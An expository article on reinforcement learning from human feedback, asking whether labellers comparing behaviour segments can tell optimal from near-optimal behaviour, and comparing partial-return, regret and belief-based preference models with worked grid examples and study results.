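# Can people tell optimal from near-optimal behaviour? Human comparisons in complex tasks and the interfaces meant to improve them

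## How machines learn from comparisons of behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a computer system on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person, the labeller, sees two samples of the system's behaviour and says which is better. A program uses many such answers to estimate what the labeller values, and the system then practises until it scores well on that estimate. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games. Since 2019 they have also used it on language models, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) credits it with much of the success of ChatGPT. In the method's basic form, the system learns about its goal only from the labellers' answers, so it cannot learn differences that labellers cannot see.

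### Why ask for comparisons

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) receives a number after each action, called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, which is easy for a game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the usual starting point for the modern method, gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples where it is hard. The rule would have to be written in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple rule that roughly captures the task will often produce behaviour that satisfies the rule but isn't what its writer wanted. Roboticists still raise this problem. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write that reward functions take expertise to design and remain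 open to "reward hacking", in which an agent scores highly in ways nobody intended.

A person could instead demonstrate the task and let a program copy the demonstration or infer the goal from it. But people can judge some behaviour that they cannot demonstrate. For example, it is hard to show a robot with many joints and a non-human body how to move, though an onlooker may recognise good movement. Lambert writes that with text, too, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

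Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare behaviours rather than score them, because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores.

### The method of 2017

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. The agent acted in its environment and trained on rewards from a neural network as if they were real ones. A program picked pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sent them to a labeller, who chose the better clip, called a tie, or answered "can't tell", in which case the program dropped the pair. The network fitted its reward function to all the answers so far. As the agent improved, it produced new behaviour to compare.

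Collecting comparisons throughout training matters. When the researchers collected them all at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

Labellers typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair of clips. With 700 human answers per task, agents in eight simulated robotics tasks performed almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more uneven in seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers each. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which the researchers had no clear idea how to write a reward function, from 900 answers given in under an hour.

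The researchers used short clips to get the most information from each minute of labelling. Longer clips gave the program more information per clip but less per frame, while with very short ones labellers spent most of their time working out what was going on. The researchers gave labellers written instructions to pick the clip in which better things happened, judging each clip only by the events they saw in it and not by how the agent had got into its situation. If the agent was already dead when a clip began, labellers were to treat the clip as average play.

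The labellers were told to ignore the past and the future, but they may not have done so completely. In Enduro, a driving game, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, which seems to give credit for a pass that had not happened yet.

### The terms, and one example

The *state* $s_t$ is the situation the agent is in at step $t$, the *action* $a_t$ is what it does there, and $r_t$ is the reward that follows. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *segment* $\sigma$ is a short stretch of behaviour, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_n)$, such as one of the clips above. The labeller sees the states and actions but not the rewards.

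The *partial return* of a segment is the sum of the rewards inside it, $r_0 + r_1 + \cdots + r_{n-1}$. The *optimal value* of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the reward that the agent can still expect from there if every later decision is the best one. *Regret* combines the two. Where actions have certain outcomes,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \left[\,r_0 + \cdots + r_{n-1} + V^*(s_n)\,\right].$$

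Regret is the reward the agent could have expected at the start of the segment, minus the sum of the reward it collected and the reward it can still expect at the end. It is zero for an optimal segment and positive for any other.

In a grid where every move earns a reward of −1 and the episode ends at a goal square, an agent five steps from the goal is in a position with an optimal value of −5. If it makes two moves towards the goal, it collects −2 and ends three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. If it takes one step towards the goal and then bumps into a wall, it ends four steps away and the regret is 1. If it takes two steps away from the goal, it ends seven steps away and the regret is 4. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) drew nearly the same example in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, with one segment of regret 4 and one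 of regret 0, and suspected that their readers would prefer the segment with regret 0.

All three segments have the same partial return, −2, so the rewards alone within each segment give no reason to prefer walking to the goal over walking away from it.

When chance affects outcomes, the definition also needs $Q^*(s,a)$, the reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and decides perfectly from then on. The regret of a single action is $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its actions. This version measures the quality of decisions and excludes luck. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed regret as an account of human answers in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They use a lottery ticket to show how regret differs from partial return. Buying a ticket is a poor decision even if it wins, but a winning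 ticket has an excellent partial return.

### From answers to a reward function

People do not answer with perfect consistency, so the program needs a formula for the probability of each answer. This formula is the *preference model*. The standard choice works like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Give each segment a score $f(\sigma)$. The probability that the labeller prefers $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is then a logistic function of the gap:

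$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2)]}}.$$

When the two behaviours have equal scores, the probability of preferring either one is 0.5. The probability of preferring the higher-scoring behaviour rises towards 1 as the gap between the scores widens. Christiano and colleagues used partial return as the score and allowed for some random answers. In 2022, Knox and colleagues kept the logistic function but used negative regret as the score. On the grid, these two scores produce labellers who choose very differently.

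| Segment | Steps left to the goal | Partial return | Regret | Chance of losing to "two steps towards", judged by partial return | Chance of losing to it, judged by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | 3 | −2 | 0 | – | – |
| One step towards, one bump | 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Two steps away | 7 | −2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The figures 0.73 and 0.98 depend on the units. If the penalty for each move were 2, the first would rise to 0.88, although the best route would stay the same. A fitted reward function therefore reflects both which behaviour is better and how consistently labellers judged it to be better.

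*Reward learning* is the search for the reward function that makes the labellers' actual answers as probable as possible. In practice the program minimises the cross-entropy loss,

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1) \,\right],$$

where the sum runs over all the compared pairs. The weights $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ are (1, 0) if the labeller chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. Suppose a labeller prefers two steps towards the goal to the step and the bump. Under the true rewards, the regret model assigns that answer a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller chosen the other way, the loss would have been 1.31. The partial return model has a loss of 0.69 in either case, the same as a coin toss. The program adjusts its estimated rewards until the total over all the answers is as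 small as it can make it.

Wang and colleagues still use the same logistic model of summed rewards and loss in 2026, and Lambert presents both as standard for language models, where a whole written answer takes the place of a segment. Partial return remains the usual score. *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a way to learn from segments without a fitted reward function, reports that most existing work assumes partial return.

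Part of the reason may be that the choice of score makes no difference in some settings. If two agents both start five steps from the goal and reach it in five and seven moves, their returns are −5 and −7 and their regrets are 0 and 2, so the gap is 2 by either score. The two models differ when somebody cuts behaviour into pieces that end before its consequences arrive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) avoids the problem by comparing whole trajectories, but this makes it harder for the program to work out which moment of a long trajectory led to the preference. Most training of language models also avoids it, because it treats an answer as a single step. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the differences between preference models largely disappear in that case. They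 expect those differences to matter more once language models train on longer chains of decisions.

### Bad, almost best and best

Spotting bad behaviour and telling the best behaviour from the almost best are different abilities, though they are easily confused. On the grid, a labeller can spot bad behaviour just by noticing that the agent is walking away from the goal. To tell the best from the almost best, the labeller has to notice a single wasted move, which in anything more complex than an open corridor requires knowing the shortest route from the agent's square. A necessary detour around an obstacle and a pointless detour can look identical to someone who has not worked out that route.

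In a 2022 experiment, Knox and colleagues asked people to compare the routes of a delivery van on a grid. They designed the task so that bad behaviour would be easy to identify but optimal behaviour would be hard to determine from most squares, and they thought many common tasks were like this. They also excluded the answers of anyone who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. If many of the pairs involve hitting a sheep, a high rate of agreement with the true reward across all pairs may be very weak evidence that people can judge the close ones.

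The argument that judging is easier than doing concerns telling good from bad, so it doesn't show that people can tell optimal from near-optimal behaviour. People comparing two options are not asked whether either is the best available. Lambert notes that the chosen answer need only beat the alternative shown, and that both may be wrong. The logistic formula assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the probability of a person choosing the better option falls smoothly from 0.98 at a regret gap of 4 to 0.73 at a gap of 1, and stays above one half however small the gap.

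"Near-optimal" has a double meaning as well. A near-optimal *segment* is a stretch of behaviour with a small regret, like the step and the bump. A near-optimal *policy* is what a researcher hopes to have at the end of training, and the studies measure it by *normalised return*. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define this as

$$\frac{V^{\pi} - V^{U}}{V^{*} - V^{U}},$$

where $V^{\pi}$ is the average return of the learned policy over the possible starting states, $V^{U}$ that of purely random moves and $V^{*}$ that of an optimal policy. Random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 1, and anything above 0.9 counts as near-optimal. (The 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues prints $V^*$ alone below the line, which would not in general give an optimal policy the score of 1 that the same paper reports for it.)

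A policy can waste moves and still pass the threshold. Suppose that random moves on the grid took 105 steps on average to reach the goal from five steps away. A policy that wasted one move on every trip would then score 0.99, and one that wasted nine would still pass. A labeller who never noticed a single wasted move might therefore do no harm by this measure. But a useless policy can also have small regrets. An agent that bumps into the same wall forever never reaches the goal, yet its regret in any two-move segment is only 2, half that of an agent walking away from the goal.

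### Three views of the labeller

Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people comparing behaviour recognise what is optimal, or come close enough that regret predicts their choices better than partial return does. They acknowledge that this is an assumption and that it will be less true where people have less expertise. The assumption is appealing partly because unlimited answers based on regret provably reveal which policies are optimal.

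A rival view is that people judge behaviour by what they expect to happen next, whether or not they are right. Marklund and Van Roy expressed this as a formula in 2024. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the score of a segment as the reward collected so far plus the reward anticipated afterwards. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) also studies labellers' beliefs. On this view, someone who wrongly thinks the goal is at the other end of the grid will carefully and consistently prefer the two steps that lead away from the real goal.

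Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that better design can improve people's judgements. They change the training, the information on the screen or the wording of the question, but not the labeller's goals, so that the answers come closer to whatever preference model the program assumes.

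## The view that people recognise optimal behaviour

The case for regret starts from clips in which the rewards are a poor guide to people's preferences. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a car travelling fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends just before the crash, so its rewards add up to zero. In the second, the car begins on course for the wall but escapes with a scrape, which incurs a small penalty. Someone who judged by partial return would prefer the first clip, but most people would surely prefer the second. The regret model also predicts this preference, assuming that nobody could have driven better from the second clip's starting position.

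Chess, go and football raise the same difficulty for whole games, because the reward stays constant until the game ends.

### What the model assumes

Knox and colleagues state three assumptions behind the regret model: labellers' choices follow the logistic formula, known in economics and psychology as the Luce-Shepard choice rule; labellers prefer a good decision to a lucky one when chance plays a part; and they can identify optimal and suboptimal segments. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on training and the interface, and they expect people to depart from any simple model, including the regret model.

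Only the assumption about identifying optimal segments concerns what people can see, and it is the one that Knox and colleagues expect to weaken when people have less expertise. They liken it to the assumption, built into many programs that learn from demonstrations, that the demonstrator is optimal apart from some noise. The analogy is misleading in one respect, because people demonstrate tasks they know how to do, whereas researchers often ask for comparisons because nobody can demonstrate the task. A labeller who has never controlled a one-legged robot has little basis for knowing what its best possible backflip looks like.

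*SP3O* raises the related objection that a labeller who answers by regret must know or estimate how much worse each action is than the best one available. The paper proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which the labeller only has to understand how the agent on screen behaves and where that behaviour leads.

### Why unlimited answers would reveal the best policies

Knox and colleagues prove that if labellers do answer by regret, unlimited answers would reveal every optimal policy, a property they call identifiability. The proof assumes an idealised setting in which labellers compare every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, infinitely many times, and the program can choose from all possible reward functions. The theorem doesn't depend on the logistic formula. It requires only that labellers choose the segment with the lower regret more than half the time, and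 choose each segment equally often when the regrets are equal.

The proof has five steps.

1. With unlimited answers, the program knows how often labellers prefer each segment in every pair. The loss is lowest when the fitted reward function reproduces all these probabilities exactly.
2. The probabilities rank the segments. If labellers prefer one segment to another more than half the time, it has the lower regret. If they split evenly, the regrets are equal.
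3. Regret cannot fall below zero, and only optimal segments have a regret of zero. The optimal segments therefore tie for first place, and nothing else joins them there.
4. Every action in a first-placed segment is among the best available in its state, and every best action appears in some first-placed segment. A policy is optimal if it takes only such actions, so the first-placed segments fix the whole set of optimal policies.
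5. The fitted reward function produces the same ranking as the true one. It therefore has the same segments in first place and the same optimal policies.

Step 3 fails if people cannot tell optimal from near-optimal behaviour. On the grid, labellers must choose two steps towards the goal over a step and a bump more than half the time. If they overlook the bump and choose each segment equally often, the two segments tie for first place, and a program that treated their answers as correct would classify bumping into the wall as an optimal action. This would happen even if the same labellers always noticed an agent walking away from the goal, because the proof depends on the top of the ranking, where the differences are hardest to see.

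In another respect the theorem requires little, since a majority of 51% is enough. But a program with a limited number of answers would need roughly 10,000 on a single pair to be reasonably sure that a 51% majority was not an even split. It would need only about 20 if the majority were 73%, the figure the logistic formula gives for the grid example. The theorem's practical usefulness therefore depends on how quickly people's choices approach 50% as the regret gap shrinks, and the theorem assumes that they never reach it.

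### Where partial return fails

Partial return has no such guarantee, even if labellers follow it perfectly. Knox and colleagues show this with a choice between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0, and a risky one, which wins or loses with equal probability. A loss gives −10. The agent should take the risk if a win gives 11, since the average reward is then 0.5, but not if a win gives 9, which lowers the average to −0.5.

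| Segment | Partial return | Regret if a win pays 11 | Regret if a win pays 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Risky action, win | 11 or 9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Risky action, loss | −10 | 0 | 0.5 |

A labeller who always chose the higher partial return would rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize was 11 or 9, so no program could learn from these answers whether to gamble. A labeller who always chose the lower regret would rank both the winning and the losing gamble above the safe action when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9.

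In theory, random errors can make partial return sufficient for learning optimal behaviour, because their frequency shows how large the gaps in return are. Under the logistic formula, a labeller would wrongly prefer the safe action to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and about once in 8,000 if it were 9. The program would have to learn whether to gamble from the difference between those two error rates. Knox and colleagues call relying on such a specific form of noise an undesirable crutch.

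They also simulated labellers on small grids with risky squares. When a risky square gave a reward of either 1,000 or −50, programs that learned from partial return failed to reach a near-optimal policy in any of ten grids, with or without random errors in the answers. Programs that learned from regret succeeded in every grid, at all four combinations of rewards.

Judging by regret is demanding for the labeller here, though. Someone who has just watched the agent lose 10 must say that it chose better than an agent that lost nothing, and must reverse that judgement if the prize drops from 11 to 9. This requires knowing the odds and the prizes, and doing a little arithmetic. The example shows how informative such answers would be, but not whether people can give them.

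Partial return has a different problem in tasks that can end sooner or later, such as reaching a goal. Adding the same constant to every reward changes the partial return of two equally long segments by the same amount, so the predicted answer stays the same. But the best policy can change. On the grid, if each move earned +1 instead of −1, the agent would do best never to reach the goal. A program that assumes partial return cannot learn from comparisons of equally long segments which of these tasks it faces. Under regret, the predicted answers change too, because they depend on which moves are optimal. Knox and colleagues suggest that this weakness of partial return may be part of the reason researchers often make every episode the same length.

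When each segment is a single step, as in most language model training, partial return also can't be used to determine how heavily later rewards should count.

### The delivery study

These arguments concern which answers would be most useful. To find out how people actually answer, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and had them judge the behaviour of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. It loses 1 for each move on ordinary road and 2 for each move on brick. Some squares hold a coin, which gives back 1, or a roadblock, which takes away 1 more.

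People can see that hitting a sheep is bad without calculating anything, but they have to count squares to tell whether the van should cut across the brick or drive around it. The researchers intended this contrast and acknowledged that it would make some violation of the regret model's assumption unavoidable.

The subjects learned the rewards as sums of money. They read instructions, played short practice games that each taught one or two rules, and then drove the van twice on the map used in the study. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments and could answer "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

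A questionnaire then tested whether the subjects understood the task. The researchers excluded 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7, and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. That left 50 people and 1,812 answers about 1,245 different pairs.

One analysis looked only at pairs with the same gap in partial return, a gap of 1 in one set and 2 in another. Within each set, the subjects' answers still correlated, at about 0.3, with how much the van's position had improved between the start and end of the segment. Partial return can't explain this correlation, so the subjects were paying attention to where the van was and where it was going, as well as to the rewards along the way.

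### What the losses mean

Knox and colleagues then measured how well each model predicted answers it had not been fitted to. They used the true rewards and fitted only a scale for each model, which sets how consistently the model predicts people will choose the better segment.

A loss is easier to interpret when converted to a probability. Raising $e$ to the power of minus the loss gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers people gave.

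| Model | Loss | Average probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformed (always 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Three fitted weights | 0.55 | 0.58 |

The improvement from 0.54 to 0.56 is more meaningful than it looks, because no model could reach 1 on these data. People disagree with one another, and each "same" answer adds at least 0.69 to the total loss whatever the model predicts. A perfect model of labellers who split 69 to 31 on every pair would have a loss of 0.62, and the loss would be 0.57 if they split 74 to 26. Regret clearly does better than partial return, but both models leave a good deal unexplained.

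But an average loss doesn't show which pairs the model predicted well. Suppose labellers chose correctly 98% of the time on the one pair in five where the difference was obvious, and guessed at random on the rest. They couldn't tell optimal from near-optimal behaviour at all, yet a perfect model of them would also have a loss of 0.57. The real subjects were probably not like this, but the average loss cannot rule it out.

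### The starting position

The regret model gives equal weight to the value of the starting position, the rewards collected and the value of the final position. Knox and colleagues also fitted these three weights to people's answers, and the resulting model predicted the answers best. Its weights suggest that people counted the value of the final position almost as much as the rewards (0.94 to 1), but the value of the starting position only about half as much (0.53).

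The starting position matters because it determines how well the agent could have done. Without it, a labeller cannot tell whether the agent skilfully escaped a bad position or was lucky enough to start in a good one. A labeller who gives it too little weight will tend to favour agents that started in good positions.

Suppose the fitted weights also applied to the simple grid. One agent starts ten steps from the goal and takes two perfect steps towards it. Another starts five steps away, takes one step towards it and then bumps into the wall. The regrets are 0 and 1, so the regret model predicts that 73% of labellers will prefer the perfect segment. With the fitted weights, about 59% would prefer the segment with the bump, because that agent ends up closer to the goal. Step 3 of the proof would then fail, because it needs a majority to prefer the optimal segment to every suboptimal one, wherever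 each began.

The delivery data included many pairs of segments with different starting positions. When two segments start in the same place, the starting value cancels out, so the underweighting has no effect. Showing labellers only pairs with a shared start might therefore make their answers match regret more closely, but they would never compare behaviour from different starting positions.

### Policies learned from the answers

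Better predictions are valuable mainly if they lead to better policies, but learning with regret has a practical difficulty because the program needs to compute the optimal behaviour under each reward function it tries. Doing this afresh at every adjustment would be slow, so Knox and colleagues prepared policies for 70 different reward functions and calculated how often each policy, starting from any square, would be expected to meet bricks, coins, sheep and so on. The program could then multiply those counts by any candidate rewards and use the highest total as an estimate of the optimal value. The researchers removed every policy that was optimal under the true rewards, so that the program could not succeed by picking a ready-made optimal policy.

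They first tried the method on simulated labellers in 100 randomly generated delivery grids. In each case the labellers followed the model that the program assumed.

| Number of answers | Grids with a near-optimal policy, regret | Grids with a near-optimal policy, partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
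| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

When the researchers also mismatched programs and labellers, a program based on partial return did fairly well with labellers who followed regret, but one based on regret did worse with labellers who followed partial return. Learning with regret may therefore be more sensitive to labellers who depart from the model. Knox and colleagues were not worried by this, since people don't appear to judge by partial return. But people can depart from regret in other ways, such as by underweighting the starting position.

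How much the choice of model mattered depended on the number of human answers. The researchers divided the 1,812 answers into equal parts and used each model to learn from each part separately. With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced a near-optimal policy, though the regret model's average score was almost always slightly higher. With between about 18 and 90 answers, the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than the other model. The difference in scores was statistically significant at every size tested except the smallest.

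Partial return did this well only because the researchers had collected extra data to help it. Their original 1,437 answers compared segments with equal numbers of moves before the episode ended, so they had the problem of the added constant. On those answers alone, the regret model reached a normalised return of 0.999, and partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving. The additional pairs included segments that ended early, which showed whether an extra move added to the reward or reduced it.

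The policies learned with partial return were also near-optimal, although that model assumes no ability to recognise optimal behaviour. Near-optimal policies are therefore weak evidence that the labellers recognised near-optimal driving. A likelier explanation is that the task is simple to describe. Its reward function has only six components, so the program needs to learn only roughly how much a brick, a coin or a sheep changes the reward, and it can learn this from many easy comparisons. A planning algorithm then finds the best route, so the labellers don't need to be able to judge whether a particular detour around brick was worthwhile.

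This is encouraging for the method, at least in tasks that a few known features can describe. When a neural network must learn which features of a video or an essay matter, there is less reason to expect that it can predict the answers to hard comparisons from the answers to easy ones.

### Whether the subjects recognised optimal behaviour

The study supports the claim that regret describes people's answers better than partial return does. It does not establish the stronger claim that people can reliably tell optimal from near-optimal behaviour.

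The partial return model is easy to outperform on a grid. On plain road, as on the simple grid, it predicts that people are equally likely to prefer a van heading for its destination or a van heading away, unless the episode ends. Any model that assumes people notice the direction of travel will do better. Knox and colleagues also chose many of their pairs because the partial return and regret models made different predictions about them. That is a sensible way to decide between the models, but it makes the difference in their losses a poor estimate of how much better the regret model would do on an ordinary sample of behaviour.

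The researchers also excluded every "can't tell" answer. A subject who couldn't work out which of two routes was better could press "same", which kept the pair in the data as a tie, or "can't tell", which removed it. If people pressed "can't tell" mostly when the difference was small, the remaining answers overstate how well they could tell which route was better. Christiano and colleagues also dropped such answers, which does little harm when fitting a reward function. But they are some of the most informative answers in the dataset for measuring what people can see, and Knox and colleagues note that one might try to extract information from them.

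The subjects had other advantages that labellers often lack: they knew the reward function, because the researchers had taught it to them in dollars, and they had driven the van on the same map. The experiment therefore tested whether people can apply known rewards to three moves on a small, fully visible grid. Even so, 35 of the 85 people who passed the questionnaire preferred hitting a sheep in at least one comparison. Some were no doubt careless, and excluding careless workers is normal practice, but the published results describe only the 50 people who never made that mistake, about a third of those who took part.

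Defenders of the regret model can reply that it does not have to be literally true to be useful. The researchers deliberately made optimal behaviour hard to determine, and some subjects must have misjudged it, but regret still predicted their answers better and produced better policies than the standard partial return model. This is a strong argument for using regret in place of partial return. However, the model's success is little evidence that people recognise optimal behaviour, because the task was designed to break that assumption some of the time.

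### What later researchers have built on regret

The regret model has influenced the design of learning methods more than the study of labellers. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses it to train a policy from people's answers without a reward function or reinforcement learning.

Their method relies on a variant of reinforcement learning in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its behaviour varied. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ is then slightly random, and it takes better actions more often. In this setting the *advantage* of an action, which is its regret with the sign reversed, has a simple form:

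$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. If labellers choose by regret, their answers depend only on advantages, and the formula lets the program replace the advantages with the policy's own probabilities. Leaving aside any discount on later steps, the chance that a labeller prefers one segment to another becomes

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\left[\log \pi(\sigma_1) - \log \pi(\sigma_2)\right]}},$$

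where $\log \pi(\sigma)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions in the segment. The program adjusts the policy until it predicts the labellers' answers as well as possible.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and a policy steps towards the goal 90% of the time and into the wall 5% of the time. It gives two steps towards the goal a probability of 0.81 and the step and the bump a probability of 0.045. The predicted chance that a labeller prefers the two steps is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.045), or about 0.95. If labellers prefer them only 73% of the time because they struggle to see small mistakes, training will make the policy bump into the wall more often.

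Hejna and colleagues use the identifiability theorem to prove that the method recovers the optimal policy from unlimited answers if labellers follow the regret model, as the theorem assumes. Direct Preference Optimization, a widely used way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, is a special case of the method in which every segment is one step long and both segments start in the same state.

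In the main experiments, simulated robot arms performed six tasks, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. The labels came from a program that had learned to succeed at these tasks every time and could estimate the regret of each segment. With one comparison for every two segments, contrastive preference learning beat the earlier methods in five of the six tasks when the policy could read the robot's state directly. When the policy had to learn from images, contrastive preference learning roughly matched the main competing method on most tasks and trained 1.6 times faster. These results are good evidence about the algorithm, but they are no evidence about people because a program supplied the labels.

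Hejna and colleagues also tried small sets of 100 or 500 human answers about simulated walking and hopping robots. The table shows the scores; higher is better. The first baseline uses partial return to fit a reward function to the answers, and the Preference Transformer fits a more elaborate reward model.

| Dataset | Contrastive preference learning | Partial return | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
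| Walker, 100 answers | 109.2 | 99.9 | 110.2 |
| Walker, 500 answers | 48.3 | 71.6 | 76.6 |
| Hopper, 100 answers | 109.1 | 88.6 | 86.7 |
| Hopper, 500 answers | 72.4 | 60.2 | 78.9 |

The method won clearly on one of the four datasets and lost badly on another. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the answers in the bad case may not have followed regret, because one person gave them all using rules planned in advance. If so, the results depend on how the labeller decides to answer. To make up for the shortage of data, they also trained a model to predict the human answers and used it to label many more pairs, so these scores are not a direct test of whether regret explains human judgement.

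Other researchers now largely assume the account is correct. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) presents contrastive preference learning as an answer to the criticism that people don't judge by reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* cites the delivery study as a reason to generate simulated answers from regret. Such answers are always generated with knowledge of which segment is optimal, so experiments that use them cannot show what happens when a labeller lacks that knowledge.

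The most recent extension applies regret to reasoning by language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) argues that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and comparing it with what the writer could have done instead. The paper cites psychological research on mental simulation and counterfactual thinking in support.

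Their definition of regret differs from that of Knox and colleagues in an important way. For a step $o$ taken after the text $q$,

$$\text{regret} = V^{\pi^*}(q) - Q^{\mu}(q, o).$$

Here $V^{\pi^*}(q)$ is the value of continuing optimally from $q$, and $Q^{\mu}(q,o)$ is the value of taking step $o$ and then continuing as $\mu$, the model that wrote the text, would. Knox and colleagues assume optimal decisions after each action, so a correct step always has zero regret. Under the new definition, a correct step has positive regret if the model will probably make a mistake later.

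Kim and colleagues tested the method on small open models. In one experiment, they generated about 16,000 preference pairs with four language models and had other language models judge the results. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with regret won 36.6% of comparisons on a standard benchmark, adjusted for length, against 23.9% when trained with Direct Preference Optimization. In another experiment, a computer check of the final answer determined which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was better. Accuracy on a set of school-level problems was 80.5% with regret and 77.3% with Direct Preference Optimization. A competing method that models people's aversion to losses did about as well as regret overall, and with a larger, 4-billion-parameter model it did slightly better on these problems and on a harder set.

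Kim and colleagues also cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (short pieces of text) from correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse, on the grounds that people prefer complete reasoning. Adding 30,000 such pairs raised the accuracy of Direct Preference Optimization by about 5 percentage points but barely changed that of the regret method. They conclude that the regret method already accounts for this preference. However, the labels came from a rule, and no person compared the solutions.

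None of these experiments tests whether people recognise optimal reasoning, and the argument behind them gives some reason to doubt that they do. Kim and colleagues describe two partial solutions, one on the best path and one off it. A labeller who imagines a good ending prefers the solution on the best path, but one who imagines a bad ending may prefer the other. If people judge this way, their answers reflect what they expect to happen, and they will pick out the optimal behaviour only when their expectations are right.

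## The view that people judge by what they expect to happen next

A short segment ends before the outcome is visible, so a labeller has to imagine the rest. The regret model assumes that labellers imagine the best possible play. The rival view is that they judge by what they expect to happen, given their beliefs about the agent and the world. Those beliefs can be wrong, and two people who want the same thing may give opposite answers because their beliefs differ.

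*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this view with a robot that should reach a treasure as quickly as possible on a small grid. In one clip, the robot makes one move and ends at the left edge. In the other, it makes two moves and ends closer to the treasure. Each move gives a reward of −1, so the first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would favour the second. However, someone would have good reason to favour the first if they believed that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

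### Two formulas for expectations

Marklund and Van Roy score a segment by its *bootstrapped return*,

$$r_0 + \cdots + r_{n-1} + \hat{V}(s_n),$$

which is the reward so far plus the labeller's own estimate, $\hat{V}$, of the reward still to come. The estimate doesn't have to be accurate, and it doesn't have to assume good play.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes a *belief-based* model, in which the labeller imagines how the agent will behave and judges each action against that. If $\pi_b$ is the imagined policy, the score of a segment is the sum over its actions of

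$$A^{\pi_b}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^{\pi_b}(s).$$

Here $V^{\pi_b}(s)$ is the expected reward from state $s$ if the imagined agent makes every decision, and $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the expected reward if it takes action $a$ first and then acts as usual. An action scores above zero if it is better than what the labeller expected the agent to do.

Both scores go into the same logistic formula as before. When each action has only one possible outcome and later rewards count as much as immediate ones, the intermediate values cancel and all four scores take a similar form.

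| Score | Formula | What the labeller must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | rewards | Nothing beyond the clip |
| Bootstrapped return | rewards + $\hat{V}(s_n)$ | A guess about what follows the clip |
| Belief-based | rewards + $V^{\pi_b}(s_n) - V^{\pi_b}(s_0)$ | How the imagined agent would do from the end and from the start |
| Negative regret | rewards + $V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$ | How the best possible agent would do from the end and from the start |

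If a labeller understands the world and expects perfect play, the belief-based model and regret predict the same answers. Bootstrapped return differs from both because it ignores the starting position. Subjects in the delivery study gave the starting position about half the weight that regret requires, which puts them roughly midway between regret and bootstrapped return.

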